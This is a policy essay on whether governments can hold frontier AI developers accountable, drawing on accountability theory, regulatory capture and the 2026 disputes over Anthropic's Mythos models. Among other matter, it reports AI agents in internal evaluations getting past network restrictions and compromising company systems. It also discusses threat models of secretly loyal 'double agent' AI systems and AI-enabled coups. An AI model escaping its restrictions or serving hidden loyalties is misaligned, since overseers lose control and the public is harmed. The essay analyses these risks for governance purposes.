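# AI Companies, Governments and Accountability: What Aviation, Medicines and Nuclear Power Show

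## Power, accountability and what an overseer needs

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Only a handful exist. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind), and those in China include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Public laboratories play a small part. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Kim (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*. The state mostly observes AI development from outside, whereas it helped build the early internet before private firms arrived. The US Defense Department set the internet's research agenda, and federal agencies defined its protocols.

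Governments have very unequal power over AI developers. The United States and China can tax, search, sue or ban the developers on their territory, but they also badly want those developers to succeed. Most other governments host no frontier developer. Their hospitals, companies and ministries use AI services from abroad, and these governments can withhold little except access to their markets.

Writers disagree about whether anyone can hold the companies to account under these conditions. Some think the companies have outgrown public control. Others think the state is still the stronger and more dangerous party, and still others expect industry bodies, markets and courts to hold the companies to account. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "power" and "accountability" to mean different things.

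### Accountable to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability narrowly, which makes the definition usable. It describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

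A company that publishes a safety report voluntarily is not giving an account in Bovens's sense, because it has no obligation to publish one. The explanation also has to go to a particular forum that can respond. Consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, like a ruined career. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot order anything may still get results, because a parliament reads the findings and can put pressure on a minister.

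Transparency alone is not enough. A developer could post every test result online, and there might still be nobody responsible for reading the results, questioning them and acting on them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the decision records it proposes for AI companies, arguing that the name on a record "is decoration" if the record can't change anything.

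Coercion is also different from accountability. A government that cuts off a company's electricity has power over it, but has not asked for or heard an explanation. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and excludes orders and financial incentives that do not work through explanation and justification. An AI company's home state can usually put it out of business, but that does not mean the company answers to anyone for its ordinary decisions, such as which tests to skip before a release.

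Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, while people who worry about dangerous technology would rather have someone check beforehand. The two overlap, because Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences and actors who expect hard questions later tend to adjust their plans in advance. A licensing procedure in which the firm must justify its product and the regulator can refuse it is both control and accountability.

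Bovens was writing about public bodies, which face political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. A company faces a different set, each with its own concerns. Shareholders can replace the board, but they mostly ask about the value of their shares, so a company can satisfy them while endangering everyone else. Customers can leave, but they have no right to an explanation. Courts can compel testimony and award damages, usually after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue. Regulators can ask about risk before any harm occurs, if a statute lets them. Voters have no direct relation with the company and act through legislatures and the agencies that legislatures create. Voters in a country without an AI developer therefore depend on another country's legislature to act.

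Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. There is a matching problem of many hands, where outsiders struggle to work out who inside an organisation decided what. Forums often deal with this by holding the whole organisation responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision at an AI company, with a record of who objected beforehand.

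### Three kinds of business power

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They object to accounts in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. States fine AI companies and restrict chip exports, but they also subsidise these companies and promote them as national champions. Companies lobby against rules and threaten to relocate, while also selling surveillance and military tools to states. Singh and Reuel illustrate these moves with case studies but do not measure how often they work, so the paper is more useful for identifying the moves than for judging which side is winning.

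The most visible kind of business power is instrumental power, which companies use deliberately through lobbying, campaign money and jobs for former officials. Companies also have structural power, which requires no deliberate action. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments in market economies depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue, so officials protect business confidence without being asked. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024. In a country like that, the threat of relocation alone could deter strict oversight. The sums in AI are large enough to matter even to the biggest economies. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth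 up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

A company can also control a system that the state relies on, as large banks have long done. An article in The Conversation explains that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates through the banks it supervises, and in a crisis needs the big ones to take over those that fail. It can hardly close the largest banks without damaging its own ability to do both. An AI developer whose models ran inside tax offices and military planning would have similar power, and could use it faster than an investor could, because a supplier can cut off service immediately while an investor takes longer to leave.

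Limits on campaign spending and registers of lobbyists address only instrumental power. They don't reduce the influence a company has because a finance ministry is counting on its data centres.

### Getting information from a firm that would rather not give it

An information asymmetry exists when the regulated firm knows things about its product or conduct that the regulator does not. Economists usually treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal cannot fully observe the circumstances or effort of the agent acting for it, so the agent has room to pursue other interests. With a frontier developer, the hidden circumstances would include what a new model can do. The hidden conduct would include how hard the company tested the model and how it uses the model internally before release (internal deployment). The comparison is imperfect because a developer works for its owners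 and never agreed to work for the regulator, but the gap in knowledge is much the same.

Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argue in *Seeking Truth for Power* that firms know far more about risks than governments do because they learn about them in the normal course of business, from their own tests, from complaints and from running the production process. They add that a government would have to reproduce all this at great expense. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine to their products. Its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The agency learned far more from industry informants and from the companies' patent applications, in which they had boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine.

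A further difficulty with AI is that the firm may not know either. Kim points out that developers scale up their models, observe what emerges and adjust. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. In June, a regulator entitled only to the company's conclusions would presumably have learned nothing, while one with a right to the raw logs and staff able to read them would have had a chance of finding out. So it matters a lot whether a regulator has access only to documents or also to data, staff, sites and the systems themselves.

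And a firm may prefer not to find out. Coglianese and colleagues remark that ignorance pays when knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes.

If the firm does know, the regulator's difficulty is the firm's incentives. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two firms, each of which can stay silent or reveal what the industry knows. Each pair below gives Firm A's payoff, then Firm B's.

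| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Firm A reveals | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

Both firms do best if both keep quiet, and they will if they trust each other. But if A expects B to talk, A should talk too, because it then gets 6 instead of 0. With these payoffs, A does better by talking if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that B will talk.

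Suppose instead that B gets 11 for revealing while A stays silent, perhaps because B has a cleaner process and a strict rule would hurt A more, and that A's payoff when both reveal falls to 4. B will now reveal whatever A does. A foresees this and also reveals, getting 4 instead of 0. The firms end up with 4 and 6 when they could have had 10 each. A regulator can therefore look for the firm that already has B's interests, or create one by rewarding any firm that reveals what it knows. Something like this happened in the 1970s with the ozone-damaging gases in spray cans. The aerosol industry opposed a ban on them until S.C. Johnson, which had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, announced that it would stop using them. This showed officials that a ban was feasible.

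Industries protect themselves by punishing firms that talk to regulators. A former retail executive told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, competitors remembered and tried to delay some of its new construction.

The available methods differ mostly in how much pressure they involve. In 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal agencies' requests for information, estimated that 39.7 per cent of authorised requests were conditions for some benefit, 38.4 per cent were mandatory on pain of penalty and 21.9 per cent were voluntary. Compulsion sounds strongest, but an agency has to know what to ask for, firms answer narrowly, and it is hard to prove that an answer is incomplete. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act companies had to hand over their studies of toxic substances or risk fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation.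 When the Environmental Protection Agency offered an amnesty, they came forward with 11,000 old studies that they had never disclosed. (Some said that the rules had been unclear.)

Agencies can also require information before they grant a permission. Firms then have to disclose something, but they can still omit or play down unfavourable facts, as the drug company Eli Lilly did when it left overseas deaths out of its application to sell a medicine called Oraflex. Agencies can also reward firms for openness. The US workplace safety agency exempts firms from routine inspections if they open their safety programmes to a thorough review. Sometimes an agency simply asks. The FDA had no authority to inspect cigarette plants, and nobody on its tobacco team had been inside one until the head of Philip Morris agreed to a tour.

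Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for a willing source before issuing a subpoena, because a demand creates a hostile relationship that is hard to undo. They think private, informal contact gets the most information from willing sources because it protects them from retribution, but critics of regulators worry about this kind of contact.

### Leverage and the gatekeeper

Regulatory leverage is a regulator's ability to withhold permission, impose a fine, order changes or shut down an operation when a firm refuses or fails to comply. These powers are not equally useful. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power*, distinguished several kinds of power in a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA*. Directive power is the ability to order companies to do things, such as submit to inspections. Conceptual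 power is the ability to shape a field's vocabulary and methods, as the FDA did with its three phases of clinical trials. Gatekeeping power comes from the ability to veto a new drug before anyone may sell it.

Much of the effect of gatekeeping is invisible. Carpenter gives the example of a company that drops a promising compound halfway through trials because it expects the FDA to reject it. The agency's power has influenced the company's decision without an order or a refusal, and usually without a news story.

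Gatekeeping also shifts the burden of proof from the state to the firm. When the state must prove harm before it can act, a firm can benefit from not knowing whether its product is dangerous. Requiring the firm to prove safety before it can sell, as with new medicines, gives it a reason to find out. I think few other tools do as much for a short-staffed regulator, because control over permission gives it both information and leverage.

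Gatekeeping power also has limits. Carpenter expected the FDA's power to decline as other countries' drug markets grew, because companies would depend less on American sales. By the same logic, a country with a large market can be an effective gatekeeper for AI even if it has no frontier developer, but a country with a small market probably cannot. A ministry that runs on a company's models will also hesitate to ban them. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that, in most AI laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

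### Capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it regulates instead of the public. People usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, although his article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler went further than this definition, arguing that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

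Stigler's argument starts from the power to coerce, which only the state has. An industry can use this power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought keeping out rivals was often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

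He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less) and where roads were good. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. This is decent evidence that interests shape rules, but it falls well short of showing that industries control their regulators, especially as the railways were using rules against another industry. According to a ProMarket essay that otherwise admires the article, Stigler overclaims. Carpenter adds the counterexample that the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers that the FDA acquired.

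Later work describes a subtler influence than purchase. James Kwak, who studied the financial regulation that preceded the crisis of 2007–2009, called it cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially, and this can happen without corruption. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that this is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several causes and data on regulators' friendships are scarce. Claims that capture explains a lax decision therefore call for some caution, since the regulator may have lacked information or legal powers, or simply been wrong.

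For AI, cultural capture looks like the more pressing worry. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, used to work for them, or would like to, and a regulator needs their help. Stigler's version of capture also applies, since a licence that only a few rich companies could obtain would benefit those companies.

### Information, leverage, independence

An overseer needs information about what the firm is doing, leverage over the firm if it refuses or fails, and independence from anyone with an interest in a particular answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues give nearly the same list, but with authority in place of leverage, and they add time. Time can be included under information and leverage, because the overseer needs information before the decision and must be able to use its leverage while that can still change the outcome. An overseer can have each of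 these to a greater or lesser degree, and the easiest way to see why each is necessary is to consider an overseer that lacks it.

An institute's engineers might sit inside a developer's offices, read every log and test result, and discover that a new model can break into hospital networks. If they tell the company and it still releases the model on schedule, the institute has some leverage only if it may publish its findings or report them to a body with powers of its own. A confidentiality agreement would remove that leverage and leave the institute able only to watch. The FDA came close to this position with tobacco. After years of gathering evidence, it lost in the Supreme Court, which held in 2000 that tobacco products lay outside the agency's jurisdiction.

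A commission might have the power to fine a developer a tenth of its turnover or switch off its data centres, but no right of entry and no technical staff. It would learn about problems from newspapers. Its threats may even make matters worse, because a company that fears a huge fine for what it writes down has good reason to write down less. It would also tend to punish the companies that own up, since those are the only ones it can catch.

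Finally, imagine an inspectorate with full access and the power to halt any release. The developer pays for it and can decline to renew its contract. The inspectors know what is wrong and could stop it, but year after year they find reasons not to. Industry money or staff need not have this effect, and real arrangements are more mixed. Boeing's own engineers made safety findings on the government's behalf for the 737 MAX airliner, and nuclear operators fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants.

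The same inspectorate fails in a different way if it answers to a single politician who can dismiss its director at will. That politician can use a safety finding to punish a developer that has given offence, or a clean report to reward one that has been helpful. The company is under firm control, but it has to justify its loyalty rather than its safety. Independent inspectors must also answer to someone. They are actors too, in Bovens's sense, and they need forums of their own, such as courts that can overturn their orders and a legislature that can question them in public, with enough of these that no one person controls them all.

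## The view that AI companies have outgrown public control

Some critics think the leading AI developers are already too powerful for governments to hold to account, or soon will be. One of them, Karen Kornbluh, ran the US government's National AI Office under President Biden. In *Democracy should have the keys* (2026), she describes AI as "a handful of companies with incentives of their own" and asks whom they answer to. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, argues in her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) that technology companies have taken over powers that belong to democratic governments. In an interview with Ortega (2026), *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos*, she said AI puts democracies as we know them at risk.

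These critics differ in emphasis, but their case rests on roughly the same three claims:

1. A few firms make decisions that have consequences for the public.
2. Those firms have the knowledge, staff and computing power that anyone would need to judge the decisions.
3. Governments depend on the firms.

The conclusion is that no public body can make the firms answer for what they do. Some who accept the claims do not fully accept this conclusion. Kornbluh thinks democracies can still get control if they act soon. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that governments had chosen to help the AI industry instead of restraining it, which is different from saying that they are too weak.

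### Who decided who could use Mythos

The critics' best example is a decision Anthropic made in the spring of 2026. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

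Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic to choose the right organisations. UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, summed up the objection: "No government mandate. No international oversight. No national accountability."

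That is correct about the mandate, since no law specified whom Anthropic should admit. But the US government was involved from the start. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was having "ongoing discussions" with American officials about what the model could do. It did not say what the officials had asked for or whether they could have changed the list.

The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. Officials worried about misuse, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the service for the government, whose National Security Agency was already using Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's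 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits several weeks of "close collaboration" with the US government and others, so the officials had presumably dropped their objection or got something in return.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went beyond requests and barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models: Fable 5, a version of the technology with more safeguards that was already public, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version that the company was preparing for selected users. The department feared that users could get round ("jailbreak") the safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.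 The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The company would also coordinate with the government before widening access to Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

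Anthropic made the first decision alone, or nearly alone, and within three months it needed the government's approval for a similar one. This is evidence against the claim that private firms decide such things by themselves, but much weaker evidence that anyone held Anthropic to account. Nobody required the company to justify its April list in public, and the officials who took over in June didn't publish a reasoned case either.

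Private decisions with public consequences are ordinary. Banks decide who gets credit, and drug companies decide which diseases to work on. Anthropic had to do something with Mythos, and a general release would have let attackers use it before most software makers could repair their products. The complaint makes most sense as an objection that there was no forum where Anthropic had to explain its choice of partners, even if it chose well.

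### Eighty-one billion dollars against ten million

The critics also say that governments could not judge such decisions even if they had the right to. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) says that AI companies' resources "dwarf the regulators'". Her example is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has a budget of about $10 million a year. The FDA spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs, about 210 times as much.

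The gap looks even bigger when CAISSI is compared with the companies. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, which is about 8,100 times CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million. Kornbluh says that the offering made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each, enough for any one of them to fund the testing centre for a decade. It must be hard for the centre to hire the same kind of person.

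These comparisons don't show that Anthropic is richer or stronger than the state. The company raised the $81 billion once and can spend it only once. Its market value is what investors think the whole company is worth, and nobody can spend that like income. A government, by contrast, collects revenue every year. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion annually, so it takes in $81 billion in less than a week. It can also raise taxes, change the law and arrest people, which no company can do.

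The United States has chosen to spend very little on testing AI. Congress could multiply CAISI's budget by a hundred with a negligible effect on total federal spending, and the centre would still have less than half of what the FDA spends on regulating drugs.

A regulator doesn't have to spend as much as the firm it oversees. If the firm has to prove that its product is safe, it pays for most of the testing, and the regulator pays for people who can judge whether the tests were good. Governments already have some of these people. Anthropic says that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute joined private testers and its own staff in attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

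The June order is less reassuring about what officials know. Anthropic said that the jailbreak behind it had exposed only a few minor flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. Either the government recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over very little, or the company had misjudged or played down a danger in its own model. Outsiders had no good way to tell which, so the episode supports the critics' view that officials know too little, though it weakens their view that governments have too little power.

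The AI Now Institute also worries that governments adopt the companies' way of thinking along with their expertise. It notes that the American and British testing institutes developed methods with Anthropic and with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. In its view, this meant regulating "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". The worry resembles Kwak's cultural capture and is just as hard to prove. A testing institute without legal powers also depends on working with developers to see their models at all.

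### Governments as customers

Governments need the companies' products as well as their knowledge. In April 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating to use Anthropic's Mythos model in federal agencies while still trying to blacklist the company over a dispute about military use, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that technology leaders in federal agencies were waiting for the White House to tell them how to get the model.

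In *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, Fortunato (2026) calls the American arrangement "mutual capture". The US government has tied its AI strategy to a few private firms, and those firms answer to shareholders.

AI companies and the government depend on each other. Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares when the June order arrived. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch the models off again, could have hindered the sale. The government was also free to use other suppliers, and the Defense Department was already looking for them. A customer with several suppliers can risk upsetting one of them, and the June order shows that Washington was willing to do so with a developer whose technology its own intelligence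 agencies were using.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that governments may not always have several suppliers. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the idea that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and armies will need it against other armies that use it. Cotra thinks this dependence would be dangerous if the systems turned against their operators, but her argument about companies applies even if every system does exactly what its developer wants.

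For the last couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in the race to develop AI, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But AI systems can also do AI research. If they come to speed it up enormously, developers will make much more progress in a few months than they do now, so a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability.

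Suppose, for illustration, that company A is three months ahead of company B when AI starts to make A's research ten times faster. B reaches the same point three months later. A is still three months ahead by the calendar, but its systems are now ahead by as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old speed. If A's research keeps accelerating, the gap between their systems keeps growing.

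Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leader would then have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Human institutions and rival systems might be useless against it, and society might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the army would depend on one company. If that company had trained its AI to be loyal to the chief executive, the AI systems working for the government would in effect be double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that would threaten the US military.

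There is some evidence for the acceleration but not much yet for the decisive lead. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. In the example above, doubling the pace would turn a three-month lead into six months' worth of progress, which would help a company but hardly let it overpower a state. Rivals also catch up. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and Kornbluh notes that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Whether a company could gain a decisive lead therefore depends largely on how fast the research speeds up and whether rivals can keep copying at the same rate.

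Commenting on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch raised a different objection, that the government is more likely to nationalise the companies, partly or fully, than to be overpowered by them. A week after Cotra published, the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic. A developer needs data centres, electricity and staff, all in places the police can reach, and a government that expected a company to gain a decisive lead could step in before it did.

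The state would have to see this coming, though. If a company used its strongest model only internally, officials would have very little to notice, and by Cotra's reasoning a few months of not noticing could be enough for the company to outgrow public control. Read this way, her argument is mostly about information, because the state is stronger until quite late but may not know how little time it has left to act.

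One remedy would be to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave developers less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two other rules.

The first would require a company to sell to anyone whatever model it uses internally. No firm could then keep a secret advantage, and outsiders would at least know which models existed. But the rule would have covered Mythos, so Anthropic would have had to offer a powerful hacking tool to any buyer or stop using it. Lawmakers could limit sales to approved buyers, but someone would have to approve them, which would reopen the argument over the April list. A company could also obey the rule but keep most of its computing power for its own use, running millions of copies of the model while outsiders rented a few.

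Her other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. This directly addresses the double-agent problem. It also gives more power to whoever makes and interprets the law, which is an improvement only if those people are accountable themselves. And laws don't cover many of the things that a very capable AI might do for its owner.

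Cotra acknowledges that both rules would need a third party to check that companies complied. It would need to see inside the companies and be able to act on what it found, so her remedies depend on the kind of overseer that the critics say does not exist.

### What the campaign money bought

A simpler explanation is that oversight is weak because the companies spend money to keep it weak. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of the writer Molly White's project tracking industry money, counts more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal candidates and committees in the 2026 election cycle. Donald Trump received $42 million. The largest share, $75.1 million, went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). Its main funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and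 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Citation Needed reports that the network's Republican arm wants federal rules that would override stricter state ones.

In March, three Republicans backed by Leading the Future won primaries in Texas and North Carolina, Axios reported in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). These were safe seats, so the network probably helped choose three members of Congress.

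The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, puts the spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. That was over two fifths of what Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent in the primaries. Public First supports candidates who favour regulation, so the contest was partly between AI companies. Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic on the side of regulation and OpenAI on the side of more leeway. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, which gave Leading the Future the result it wanted and sent a warning to other legislators. But Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent political issue, as The Intercept reported, and Fortune judged that, across 35 elections, AI companies were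 getting very little in return for their millions.

The general election in November went badly for the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed also lost. The Democrats won Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes this partly to voters' anger about data centres.

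White (2026) looked at AI and cryptocurrency money together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. By the morning after the vote, the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of that was probably cryptocurrency money, because The Intercept had found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The super PACs also backed many winners, but White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* that most of them were always going to win.

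So the money bought few contested seats. This is decent evidence that AI companies cannot choose the legislature, especially as regulation is popular. Kornbluh cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the autumn in which 80 per cent of Democratic voters and 61 per cent of Republican voters supported stricter federal rules.

Election results are a poor measure of lobbying, however. The AI Now Institute describes what happened in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. Much of the industry fought it, including OpenAI, whose chief executive had told Congress the year before that regulation was "essential". Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor that it might harm California's economy, and the governor vetoed it. The bill failed without any candidate having to lose an election. A legislator who watched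 the campaign against Bores may also decide not to write a bill at all, just as drug companies drop compounds they expect the FDA to reject, and bills that were never written can't be counted.

### Cannot, or do not

At least in the United States, public bodies can make AI companies act, so the critics are wrong if they literally mean that none can. One letter took Anthropic's best models off the market within hours. Fortunato adds that China does not have the problem the critics describe, because the Chinese state does not accept a separation between public and private power. He concludes that the concentration of power in private firms is a political choice, not an inevitable result of the technology.

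The critics can reply that coercing a company is different from holding it accountable, and that the June order did little to make Anthropic answer questions about its ordinary decisions. The agencies that might ask those questions are also getting weaker. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. These rulings will make it harder for an agency to stand up to a rich company with good lawyers, or to a president who likes the company.

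The view is most convincing for countries that host no leading developer. The European Union has the world's most ambitious AI rules, but as Fortunato says, it depends on technology that it neither designs nor controls. When the American order took effect in June, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the Mythos preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Europe had no say in Anthropic's choice of partners in April or in Washington's decision to cut it off in June.

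## The view that governments are stronger and are the greater danger

A government order cut Europe off from Mythos in June, and some people find that more alarming than anything Anthropic decided in April. A state can use its police, taxes and laws against anyone, not just companies. These people think stronger state control of AI could remove a check on the state instead of adding one on the companies.

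People who hold this view come from both left and right. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of 149 former judges filed briefs supporting it, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan the year before. Some of them may not hold the wider view and may have objected only to how officials used a procurement law.

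### Why a ruler might no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader can use systems trained to obey in place of people who might refuse an order.

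Surveillance has also been limited by the number of people it requires. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, the United States would need almost two million. AI that could read messages and watch camera footage would replace most of those staff, and the government would pay for computing instead.

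Davidson and colleagues also fear company heads. An executive might build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army then buys, much like Cotra's double agents, or a small group in a company or a government might keep the most capable systems to itself. They want governments to oversee developers more closely, so they only partly share the view that governments are the greater danger. But a president already commands the army and could re-equip it legally with an order and a budget request, while an executive would have to use deception to gain similar control.

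A developer that refuses to supply a system for some purpose could then act like the officer who refuses an order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in a January 2026 essay that called for a hard line against AI abuses inside democracies. However, nobody elects developers, and one developer's refusal achieves little if a rival agrees to supply the system. Both objections came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

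### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts Anthropic's work with the U.S. government in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and it had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

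Anthropic's terms for military users had always excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to deal with, so a promise to stay within the law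 would protect people less than it seemed to.

The Pentagon thought a supplier should not decide this. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and the department took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei later told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had suggested the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, and a commander could reasonably object to that.

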